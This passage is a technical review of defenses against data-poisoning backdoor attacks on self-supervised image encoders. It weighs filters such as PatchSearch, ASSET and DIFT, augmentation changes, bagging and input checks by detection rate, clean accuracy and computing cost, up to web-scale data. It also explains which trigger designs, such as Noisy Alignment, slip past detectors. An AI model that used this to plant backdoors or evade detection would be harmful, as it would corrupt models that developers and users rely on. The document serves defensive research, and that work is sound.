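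The attack is conspicuous and not very reliable. Nine patches would cover about 45% of the image if each were 50 pixels wide, as in the attack by Saha and colleagues. Plain white squares did not work at all. One colored pattern succeeded on 62.7% of STL10 images but on none from CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet classes. Repeating the patch also makes the poisoned images easier to detect. Spectral Signatures, which had failed on SimCLR encoders, gave the poisoned images an outlier score of 7.5, compared with 4.3 for clean images.

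Shen and colleagues think a single patch fails because MAE's masking can hide it. That seems unlikely to be the main reason if the patch is 50 pixels wide. MAE divides the image into 16-pixel tiles, and a 50-pixel patch touches at least 16 of them. MAE masks 75% of the tiles, so the chance that all 16 are hidden is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%, and on average four remain visible.

Their results with CAE, which also predicts hidden parts of an image, count against this explanation too. Under it, CAE should be more vulnerable than MAE because it hides only 50% of the image. But with nine patches, the attack's success rate on STL10 was 15.7%, only slightly above the clean encoder's 12.5%. The comparison is imperfect because CAE also trained for half as many epochs and predicts coded descriptions of the hidden parts instead of pixels.

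A likelier reason is that repetition makes the trigger useful for reconstruction, as with CTRL's wave. The network can fill in hidden copies of the patch from a visible one. The number of copies should matter less to a method that aligns views. Tejankar and colleagues found this with MoCo-v3, where pasting five patches on each poisoned image instead of one raised the number of false positives only from 1,709 to 1,997.

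### Choosing among methods that align views

Switching from one view-aligning method to another is a poor defense. BYOL was about three times as vulnerable as MoCo v2 to Saha and colleagues' patch attack. Of the three view-aligning methods Pan and colleagues tested against CTRL, BYOL was the least vulnerable on CIFAR-10 but the most vulnerable on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues rate two newer attacks, BLTO and Noisy Alignment, as hardly sensitive to the training method, so switching would probably not help against them.

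No published experiment appears to have tested poisoning on DINO-style self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output for a different crop of the same image. The 2026 comparison by Dai and colleagues covers only SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. DINO is probably vulnerable to these triggers too, because it also aligns views.

### Stopping early

Liu and colleagues tested three changes to training against PoisonedEncoder, their attack, which targets individual images the attacker chooses. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in eight of ten runs with pretraining on CIFAR-10 and in seven of ten with pretraining on Tiny-ImageNet.

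Early stopping ends pretraining before the encoder has fully learned to give the chosen image and the target class similar embeddings. It lowered both the attack's success rate and the downstream classifier's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they shortened the classifier's training instead.

In contrastive training, the encoder learns the attack at about the same pace as ordinary content, so early stopping does not work well. The table gives the false positives that Tejankar and colleagues measured for two target classes at several points in a 200-epoch BYOL training run under the patch attack.

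| Epoch | Rottweiler | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | 68 |
| 40 | 392 | 66 |
| 60 | 3,145 | 285 |
| 100 | 2,690 | 1,042 |
| 160 | 1,420 | 705 |
| 200 | 1,927 | 896 |

Stopping at epoch 40 would have prevented most of the attack on "ambulance" but not the one on "Rottweiler", and it would have left the encoder far from fully trained. For "Rottweiler", stopping at epoch 60 would have been worse than not stopping early. A defender does not know the target class, so they cannot choose a safe epoch.

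Other training settings had little effect on the PoisonedEncoder attack. It succeeded in eight of ten runs at each of three batch sizes, and in five of ten at five times the normal learning rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a worse encoder, but with so few runs it could also be chance.

### Bagging

Bagging trains many models on small random samples of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. Liu and colleagues drew 100 samples of 500 images each, pretrained an encoder on every sample, and built a classifier on each encoder. The attack failed in all ten runs on both datasets. Ten runs cannot rule out a small remaining effect, since an attack that works 20% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

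Liu and colleagues point out that if the number of poisoned images is small enough, bagging provably prevents the attacker from changing the result of the vote. Intuitively, most samples then contain no poisoned images, so the models trained on them outvote the others.

At a poison rate of 1%, a sample of 500 images contains five poisoned ones on average and has only a 0.7% chance of containing none. Nearly all of the 100 encoders therefore trained on poisoned images, so clean samples cannot explain why the attack failed here. For half of the samples to be clean, the poison rate would have to fall to about 0.14%, or 70 images in CIFAR-10.

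The attack probably failed because each encoder learned too little. With only 500 training images, five of them composites, an encoder had little from which to learn either the false association or ordinary content, and the accuracy of the combined classifier dropped sharply. Larger samples would give better encoders but would also contain more poisoned images, about 50 in a sample of 5,000.

### Pretraining without random crops

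PoisonedEncoder relies on random crops that show different halves of its composite images. Without random cropping, both views show the whole composite, so the encoder can match them without giving the two halves similar embeddings. Removing random cropping reduced the attack's success to one run in ten on both datasets.

This may be complete protection. Without cropping, the classifier built on the CIFAR-10 encoder got about 61% of clean STL10 images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the chosen image would be classified as the attacker's class about 7% of the time without any attack.

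Removing crops is an extreme version of localized cropping and has the same weakness. It is unlikely to stop CTRL or the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, because neither needs mismatched views. Training without crops might even help these attacks, because the encoder is then less likely to learn the shape of objects and more likely to rely on shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues also built a version of PoisonedEncoder with a trigger, which succeeded on 96.5% of triggered STL10 images. They did not report how early stopping, bagging or training without crops affects it. Training without crops should still work, because the trigger version also uses composites. The effect of bagging is harder to predict, because a trigger that looks the same in every composite may be easier to learn from a few examples than a link between two ordinary pictures.

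## What do the defenses cost in clean accuracy, discarded images and computing time?

Of these defenses, blur and i-CutMix do best on clean accuracy and computing time combined. They need no second pretraining run, and average clean accuracy rose in every setting where researchers tested them against poisoning. Localized cropping lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and bagging or training without random crops lowered it by around thirty on CIFAR-10. Accurate filters hardly change average accuracy, but they can lower accuracy on the target class, and retraining after filtering roughly doubles the computing time.

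### Accuracy against each defense's own baseline

The research groups used different networks, training lengths and classifiers, so their accuracy figures can't be compared with one another. Tejankar and colleagues, for instance, trained the downstream classifier on only 1% of the labels. The table therefore compares each defended encoder only with the same group's undefended encoder, which was also trained on poisoned data.

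| Defense | Setting | Undefended | Defended | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-CutMix | ImageNet-100, MoCo-v3 | 70.6% | 75.6% | +5.0 | Tejankar and colleagues |
| i-CutMix | ImageNet-100, MoCo-v2 | 50.0% | 55.4% | +5.4 | Tejankar and colleagues |
| i-CutMix | ImageNet-100, BYOL | 66.5% | 67.0% | +0.5 | Tejankar and colleagues |
| PatchSearch | ImageNet-100, MoCo-v3 | 70.6% | 70.2% | −0.4 | Tejankar and colleagues |
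| Blur | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 84.96% | 89.38% | +4.4 | Satpathy and colleagues |
| Blur | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 49.8% | 56.2% | +6.5 | Satpathy and colleagues |
| Localized cropping | ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 61.2% | 56.3% | −4.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ASSET | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 85.3% | 85.9% | +0.6 | Pan and colleagues |
| ASSET | ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 66.1% | 66.8% | +0.7 | Pan and colleagues |
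| DIFT | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 87.4% | 87.0% | −0.4 | Zhu and colleagues |
| DIFT | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 49.4% | 48.1% | −1.3 | Zhu and colleagues |
| DIFT | ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 50.2% | 45.9% | −4.3 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Bagging | CIFAR-10, then STL10 | 71.5% | 43.1% | −28.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| No random crops | CIFAR-10, then STL10 | 71.5% | 39.1% | −32.4 | Liu and colleagues |

The accuracy gains with ASSET are probably too small to be meaningful. Pan and colleagues report the undefended accuracy for the checkerboard patch as 85.2% in one table and 84.7% in another, a difference almost as large as the gain against CTRL. Their largest gain was with MAE on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 87.2% to 89.9%. Because they measured only 89.2% for an encoder trained on clean data, removing the poison cannot explain the whole gain.

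The last two defenses did nearly as badly when Liu and colleagues pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.5% with bagging and to 38.0% without random crops. Early stopping can reduce accuracy by a similar amount. In a BYOL run by Tejankar and colleagues, the Rottweiler backdoor was still weak at epoch 40, but clean accuracy was only 43.6%, compared with 66.4% at epoch 200.

### Are the accuracy gains real?

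Tejankar and colleagues also trained on clean data, where i-CutMix raised accuracy from 70.5% to 75.6% with MoCo-v3 and from 49.7% to 55.9% with MoCo-v2. These gains therefore don't depend on the training data being poisoned. With BYOL, accuracy on clean data rose only from 65.7% to 65.8%, so a developer cannot count on a gain with every training method.

Most of i-CutMix's extra accuracy comes from mixing the labels, while its protection comes from pasting crops. In the MoCo-v3 test with the Rottweiler class, accuracy was 70.5% without i-CutMix and 75.6% with it. Pasting crops without mixing the labels gave 71.4% but stopped more of the attack. A defender who wants the strongest protection may therefore have to give up about four points of the gain, though accuracy would still be no lower than with ordinary training.

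The evidence for blur is less complete. Clean accuracy rose by 4.0 to 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.3 to 7.7 points on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. Gains in all six cases are unlikely to be due to chance. The attack barely affects clean accuracy, so weakening it can't explain gains this large. Satpathy and colleagues think blur makes the encoder rely on an image's overall structure instead of fine detail.

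But their baseline leaves out blur, which many developers already use. Blur is part of the original SimCLR recipe for ImageNet and of MoCo v2's default augmentations, and Liu and colleagues included it when they trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Developers who follow one of these recipes already get whatever accuracy and protection blur provides. The undefended accuracy of 85.0% is close to the 85.4% that Pan and colleagues measured with SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 data, so it is not unusually low for this research. The four-point gain is therefore best read as the benefit of adding blur to a recipe that lacks it. This comparison does not show whether blur would still help a recipe carefully tuned for CIFAR-10.

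### Why localized cropping costs accuracy

Two crops from nearly the same place share colors and textures, so the encoder can match them without recognizing the object. It also has fewer chances to learn to connect different parts of an object, such as a dog's head and legs.

Localized cropping lowers accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. On clean data, Zhang and colleagues measured a drop from 60.8% to 56.2%, almost the same as under attack. Localized cropping still keeps most of the benefit of random crops. Without any cropping, accuracy under attack fell to 31.1%, and with cropping as the only augmentation it was 44.7%.

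Zhang and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one using only clean images. Accuracy was 58.7% with a clean set equal to 20% of the pretraining data, better than with localized cropping, but fell to 49.4% with a clean set of 5%. So distillation is the better choice only for a defender who can obtain a lot of trustworthy data.

### DIFT's loss on ImageNet-100

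DIFT lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 to 4.4 points on ImageNet-100, depending on the training method, but by at most 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Interrupting the training run does not seem to be the cause of the larger drop on ImageNet-100, because accuracy there also fell by 3.7 to 4.5 points when Zhu and colleagues filtered the data by density and trained a new encoder from scratch.

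Deleting the target class would not explain an accuracy drop this large. At 50% accuracy, it would lower accuracy by only about half a point, and the same deletion should also happen on CIFAR-100, where the drop was much smaller.

A more likely cause is that both methods discard many clean images on ImageNet-100. Both look for dense groups of embeddings, and photographs of similar scenes may form such groups even when they contain no trigger. Zhu and colleagues plot detection results only for the two CIFAR datasets, so their plots don't show whether this happens on ImageNet-100.

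### How many clean images do the filters discard?

In the CTRL test by Pan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ASSET found 487 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded about 340 (0.69%) of the 49,500 clean ones. The table shows the same calculation for three of the older detectors. Without a defense, accuracy was 85.3%.

| Detector | Poisoned images found | Poisoned images left | Clean images discarded | Accuracy after retraining |
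|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 487 | 13 | about 340 | 85.9% |
| Beatrix | 367 | 133 | about 1,380 | 85.0% |
| ABL | 101 | 399 | about 650 | 85.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 184 | 316 | about 10,500 | 78.6% |

Discarding up to 1,400 clean images had no clear effect on accuracy. Activation Clustering discarded more than a fifth of the clean images, and accuracy fell by 6.7 points. In the checkerboard test, it discarded 28.6%, and accuracy fell by about 12 points. In the CTRL test, more than 98% of the images it discarded were clean.

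The harm from discarding images probably depends on which kinds are removed as well as how many. Without labels, Activation Clustering may split the images into two groups by content. The 10,500 images it discarded are about as many as two complete CIFAR-10 classes. If they came mainly from a few classes, removing them would harm the encoder much more than removing the same number at random.

ASSET discards few clean images when its false-positive rate is low, but Hou and colleagues measured a rate of 31% in their re-test. At that rate, it would discard about 15,400 clean images, even more than Activation Clustering did.

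PatchSearch discards few clean images when the training set is poisoned. At a poison rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100, it removed an average of 1,115 images with BYOL and 1,567 with MoCo-v3. Since it found about 98% to 99% of the 650 poisoned images, roughly 480 of the images removed with BYOL and 930 of those removed with MoCo-v3 were clean, in a training set of about 126,000.

On clean data, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the training set. It trains a classifier on the 20 most suspicious-looking images, which in clean data show harmless details that may also occur in many other pictures. Tejankar and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as small. Accuracy on images with a trigger fell from 64.6% to 63.2%, although no backdoor was present.

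PatchSearch lowers clean accuracy much less than distillation that uses only images the defender trusts. Tejankar and colleagues compared PatchSearch with earlier distillation results for MoCo-v2 at a poison rate of 1%. The undefended encoder's accuracy was about 50%, compared with 49.4% for PatchSearch, 44.6% for distillation on a trusted quarter of the data, and 32.1% for distillation on a trusted twentieth.

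### What average accuracy can hide

The ImageNet-100 test set has 50 images in each of 100 classes. If a defense lowers accuracy on one class from 70% to 40%, the classifier makes 15 more errors in 5,000 images. Average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

Discarding images is most likely to hurt the target class, because the poisoned images are real pictures of that class. False positives may also come from it, since its clean images lie close to the poisoned ones. Even if all 340 clean images that ASSET discarded on CIFAR-10 came from the target class, they would be less than 8% of the remaining class. The same number would be 68% of a CIFAR-100 class.

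Tejankar and colleagues' results at a poison rate of 1% show this kind of harm. Every target-class image in the pretraining data carried the trigger, so PatchSearch removed almost the whole class. The table gives averages over ten target classes with MoCo-v3. Both error counts are out of 4,950 test images from other classes.

| Encoder | Average clean accuracy | Clean images assigned to the target class | Triggered images assigned to the target class |
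|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 70.5% | 18.5 | 27.2 |
| Poisoned, no defense | 70.7% | 14.8 | 2,536 |
| PatchSearch | 70.1% | 43.4 | 76.0 |
| PatchSearch and i-CutMix | 75.0% | 39.0 | 41.4 |

PatchSearch lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points but nearly tripled the number of clean images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class. For "tabby cat", Tejankar and colleagues counted 3.4 such errors without a defense and 24.4 with PatchSearch. The classifier still trained on a few labeled pictures of the class, but the encoder had been pretrained on hardly any and probably could not separate the class well from similar ones.

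The cause seems to be the loss of the target class from the training data. At a poison rate of 0.5%, half of the target-class images were clean and most of those stayed in the data, and PatchSearch raised the average count only from 17.4 to 23.1.

The damage also makes the backdoor look stronger than it is when only triggered images are counted. With both defenses, the classifier assigned 41.4 triggered images to the target class, but also 39.0 images without a trigger. The trigger therefore made almost no difference, and most of the remaining errors come from a poorly learned class.

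These counts show how often the classifier assigns other images to the target class, but not how accurately it classifies the target class's own images. Liu and colleagues measured that accuracy for their attack without a defense and found 70.2% with a clean encoder and 69.8% with a poisoned one. Measuring it again after filtering would show how much the defense reduces it.

### Computing time

Blur, i-CutMix and localized cropping change how views are prepared, so the defender still trains only one encoder. They add little work per image compared with running the network and updating its weights.

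DIFT also needs only one pretraining run, which it interrupts to repair the encoder. Its main additional work is embedding the training images after each epoch until it has found the poison. By a common rule of thumb, computing the updates takes about twice as long as running an image through the network, so training SimCLR on both views of an image takes about six times as long as embedding the image once. Checking after each of the first 140 epochs would therefore take about as long as 23 epochs of training, or 3% of an 800-epoch run. The neighbor search and the short fine-tuning step add to this.

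Filtering and retraining requires two pretraining runs plus the detector. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, Tejankar and colleagues report 1.5 hours for PatchSearch on four GPUs and about 16 hours for MoCo-v3 pretraining. The whole defense would take about 33.5 hours, slightly more than twice as long as ordinary training. (They trained their MoCo-v3 encoders on eight faster GPUs, so the two times may not refer to the same hardware.)

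The defender can shorten the first run, because PatchSearch only needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor. If half the usual number of epochs were enough, the total computing time would fall to about 25.5 hours. But the encoder learns the backdoor at different speeds for different target classes, and a defender who stops too early may miss the attack.

Pan and colleagues report ASSET's running time only for labeled training on CIFAR-10. Training the network took 1,800 seconds on one GPU, and ASSET took another 1,800. Retraining brings the total to 5,400 seconds, three times as long as a single training run.

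The ratio should be lower in self-supervised pretraining, where each run takes longer. Pan and colleagues trained their SimCLR encoders for 600 epochs instead of 200, and SimCLR processes two views of every image. At the same speed per view, one run would take about 10,800 seconds. Two runs and the detector would take 23,400 seconds, or 2.2 times as long as one run, provided the detector needs no more training than it did with labels. A faster detector would save little, because retraining would still require a second run. Activation Clustering, for example, needed only 123 seconds in the same comparison.

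A defender who trains several encoders on the same data can run detection once and use the result for all of them, as Tejankar and colleagues did with MoCo-v3 and MoCo-v2.

Bagging takes less computing time to train than 100 ordinary encoders would, because each of its encoders trains on a small sample of the images. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, each of the 100 encoders trained on 500 images, for a total of 50,000 images per epoch, the same as one ordinary encoder on CIFAR-10. Samples of 5,000 images would make training take ten times as much computing time. Whatever the sample size, each new image has to pass through all 100 encoders and their classifiers, so the defense requires extra computing time for as long as the system is in use.

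## Do the defenses hold against newer attacks and on web-scale data?

Noisy Alignment, a 2025 attack that only adds images to the training data, still succeeded on 61% to 77% of triggered images after filtering with PatchSearch. Restricting the random crops stopped it but lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 20 points. The tests did not include ASSET, DIFT or i-CutMix. Experiments with those three defenses mostly use datasets about a thousand times smaller than a modern web collection. Poisoned images would probably be much rarer in a collection that large, so most of the images a detector flags would be clean.

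### Noisy Alignment against training-time defenses

Chen and colleagues poisoned about 650 images in ImageNet-100, or 0.5% of the dataset. With no added defense, the attack succeeded on 84.8% of triggered images with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL, 97.1% with SimSiam and 64.8% with SimCLR. Their standard recipe already blurs a random half of all views, with a strength between 0.1 and 2 pixels. Blur at this setting does not stop the attack, as expected with a trigger 50 pixels wide.

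| Defense | Training method | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | MoCo v2 | 84.8% | 61.0% | not reported |
| PatchSearch | SimSiam | 97.1% | 77.1% | not reported |
| Every crop covers at least 80% of the image | MoCo v2 | 82.3% | 0.5% | 66.1% → 42.9% |
| No random crops | MoCo v2 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 66.1% → 36.1% |

The paper gives two slightly different attack success rates for the undefended MoCo v2 encoder. Distillation on trusted clean images also brought the success rate below 1%, but with a large loss of accuracy.

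PatchSearch found 46.3% of the poisoned images with MoCo v2 and 49.1% with SimSiam. It removed 38,710 and 28,666 images in total, or about 31% and 23% of the dataset, and only about 1% of the removed images were poisoned. Because it discarded so many clean images, the poison rate hardly fell. With MoCo v2, about 350 poisoned images remained among 88,000, which is still 0.4%. Noisy Alignment succeeds more than half the time at a poison rate of 0.2%, so more than enough poisoned images remained for the attack to work.

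The trigger is a colored patch, the kind PatchSearch is designed to find, and the encoders had clearly learned it. PatchSearch may have failed because of how the poisoned images are laid out. It assumes that the trigger is the most influential small region of a poisoned image, but half of each Noisy Alignment image is a picture of the target class, and the most influential region may be there instead. PatchSearch may then have trained its classifier partly on harmless details, as it does on clean data, which would explain why it removed tens of thousands of clean images.

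Other defenses may do better. Localized cropping should work, since it also keeps the two views close together. ASSET might find these images easily, since two unrelated pictures side by side would stand out from an ordinary base set. DIFT's performance is harder to predict. Chen and colleagues' maps of the embeddings show that the poisoned images stay separate from clean ones late in training, but DIFT also needs the poisoned images to lie close to one another.

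### Other attacks that only poison data

BLTO's faint trigger can survive augmentation. With blur among the augmentations, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates on ImageNet-100 of 45.1% with MoCo v2, 77.6% with BYOL and 51.0% with SimCLR. After they corrected for the trigger's effect on clean encoders, the rates were 34.0%, 47.1% and 33.8%. They did not test BLTO against PatchSearch, which would be a poor match because BLTO's trigger covers the whole image.

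Most tests of defenses also use only one trigger and one target class. When Chen and colleagues used four triggers for four target classes at once, Noisy Alignment succeeded 92.7% to 94.3% of the time with SimSiam. They did not test a defense in this setting. A filter that learns to recognize poison from a few examples could remove the images with one trigger but miss those with the other three.

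Early stopping would not help against the CorruptEncoder attack. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with both MoCo v2 and BYOL, the attack's success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 of 300 epochs and then often declined.

### Attacks that control the training

Some recent attacks with very high success rates don't apply to a defender who runs the pretraining. In *DSBA*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who controls an encoder's architecture and training and provides the finished encoder. They state that the attack applies only when customers use an encoder from an untrusted source. The attack succeeded on 93.1% to 99.7% of triggered images across nine pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets.

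The attacker in DSBA can change the training loss, which a person who only posts images cannot do. DSBA adds a term to the loss that makes the embeddings of triggered images follow the same distribution as those of clean images. Beatrix identified about 97% of images correctly against an older attack of this kind, but below 50% against DSBA, which is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues tested DSBA only against checks on finished encoders and their inputs, so their results are not evidence against ASSET or DIFT.

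Control over training does not always make an attack stronger. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with SimSiam on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment, which does not control training, succeeded slightly more often (97.1%) than BadEncoder, which does (94.2%). A defender who starts from a downloaded encoder instead of random weights faces both kinds of attacker.

### Rare poison among 100 million images

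DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, was trained on 142 million images that software selected from 1.2 billion candidates. LAION's largest collection, which developers also use for large encoders, has 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*).

An attacker who can alter 1% of CIFAR-10 with 500 images would need a million to reach the same rate among 100 million. A lower poison rate is more realistic, and it changes what a detector's error rates mean. If p is the poison rate, the number of clean images flagged for each poisoned one is

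$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate}\times(1-p)}{\text{true-positive rate}\times p}$$

Suppose a detector catches every poisoned image and flags 0.5% of the clean ones. The table shows the result for a collection of 100 million images.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Clean images flagged | Clean images flagged per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 495,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 499,500 | 5 |
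| 0.01% | 10,000 | 499,950 | 50 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 499,995 | 500 |

The 0.5% false-positive rate is similar to what Pan and colleagues measured for ASSET. At the rates Hou and colleagues found when they re-tested ASSET, it would flag about 3,400 clean images for each poisoned one if 0.01% of the images were poisoned.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Deleting them all removes only 0.5% of the data, which should hardly affect average accuracy unless the false alarms fall mostly on a few rare subjects. Reviewing them by hand is feasible, since 510,000 images at five seconds each would take about 700 hours, but reviewers would miss a faint trigger.

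The false alarms do more harm when the defender trains on the flagged images, as in DIFT's repair step or in unlearning. At a poison rate of 0.01%, 98% of the flagged images would be clean, so both methods would mostly undo ordinary learning. Deleting the images and retraining avoids this problem, but the defender has to run web-scale pretraining twice.

A defender also could not tell from the number of flagged images whether an attack took place. The detector would flag about 500,000 images in a clean collection and 510,000 in the poisoned one. To notice the difference, the defender would have to know the false-positive rate on that collection to within about 2% of its value.

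The effect of missed images is harder to assess. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% would leave 500 of the 10,000 poisoned images in the data. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images are enough for a strong CTRL backdoor, but they make up 1% of that dataset. When the dataset size is fixed, changing the number of poisoned images also changes their share, so such experiments can't show which matters. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering a millionth of the training data was enough to make a contrastive model misclassify a test image with a trigger. That work concerned image-text training, and attacks on image-only encoders have needed much larger shares.

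Automatic selection could also raise the poison rate. DINOv2's pipeline keeps web images that resemble a smaller curated set, which includes ImageNet. Poisoned pictures of an ImageNet class are real photographs of that class with a small or faint addition, so the pipeline might keep most of them. If it kept them all, selecting 142 million images from 1.2 billion would raise the poison rate about eightfold.

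### What researchers have tested on large collections

Detection is already harder on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. In Chen and colleagues' tests against Noisy Alignment, SCAn always identified the target class on CIFAR-10 but never did on ImageNet-100. DeDe, a detector by Hou and colleagues that tries to reconstruct an image from its embedding, found 73% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 but only 49% on ImageNet-100. *DEFUSE* also found DeDe weak on larger images and attributes this to DeDe's reconstructions getting worse as images grow from 64 to 224 pixels.

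Gupta and Passerone compare ten existing defenses and discuss how well each might work on automatically collected data. They describe Activation Clustering as "untested on massive unlabeled sets". They suggest that Spectre could filter web-scraped images but say it needs a lot of computation on very large datasets. They consider PatchSearch suitable for large-scale filtering if the triggers are visible patches, but Tejankar and colleagues tested it on only 126,000 images. The comparison does not cover ASSET.

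Gupta and Passerone also propose their own detector, which trains a simple classifier on embeddings from ImageBind, a large pretrained model. One version was 100% accurate after training on only 100 images. However, the altered images in this test contained adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that make an existing classifier fail, rather than backdoor triggers. The detector had also seen perturbations of the same kind in training, and they were fairly strong, at up to a tenth of the pixel range, or about three times the limit for BLTO's trigger. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector would find images that plant a backdoor.

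### Checking inputs to a finished encoder

Few users of a large encoder can inspect its training data or retrain it. Two methods from the group behind Noisy Alignment therefore leave the encoder unchanged and check each input image. Both assume that the defender knows nothing about the training data but has other models to compare against.

*DEFUSE* uses an image generator trained to produce a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding. DINOv2 then compares that picture with the original. If the original shows a dog and the generated picture shows a parrot, a trigger has probably moved the embedding to another class.

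The method found 85.2% of images with the patch trigger and 86.8% of those with BLTO's trigger. About 81% of the images it flagged had a trigger. Apparently half the images in the test sets were triggered, so the false-positive rate would be about 20%. At that rate, if only one submitted image in a thousand carried a trigger, the method would raise more than 200 false alarms for each triggered image it found.

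The researchers also used *DEFUSE* to filter training data in which 1% of the images were poisoned, allowing it to discard up to 10% of the data. It found 43.8% of the images from the patch attack, and the attack's success rate fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised detection to 99.8% and cut the success rate to 0.1%. A classifier also raised PatchSearch's detection from 23.1% to 98.3%, and the higher figure is the fairer one because the original version of PatchSearch already includes a classifier. Reliable filtering thus required clean images equal to about 8% of ImageNet-100, which may be hard to collect for a defender who knows nothing about the training data.

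Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, rely on the observation that large encoders trained independently tend to represent the same images as similar. They train a network on clean images to detect whether the suspect encoder's embedding fits those of trusted reference encoders, by default DINOv2 and SigLIP2. A related network can replace a suspicious embedding with one that fits better.

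On a DINO encoder with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this repair lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 99.2% to 3.4% without reducing clean accuracy. Noisy Alignment was the hardest to remove and still succeeded 18.2% of the time, while the other six averaged about 1%. The success rates before the repair show that a DINO encoder can carry these backdoors, but not how well poisoned data alone would plant them, because the threat model gives the attacker control of the pretraining.

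Checking inputs leaves the backdoor in place, so the defender has to run the additional models for as long as the encoder is in use. The defender also has to trust the reference models. Both methods use DINOv2 as a reference, and its training images came from the web. An attacker who posts images publicly could in principle poison the training data of several encoders at once, though each encoder would have to learn the same trigger.

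Chen, Dong and colleagues tested attacks that compromise some of four reference encoders. When one encoder was compromised, the attack usually still failed, but it succeeded 25.7% of the time when that encoder was SigLIP2. When both DINOv2 and SigLIP2 were compromised, it succeeded 70.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 62.5% to 4.3%.
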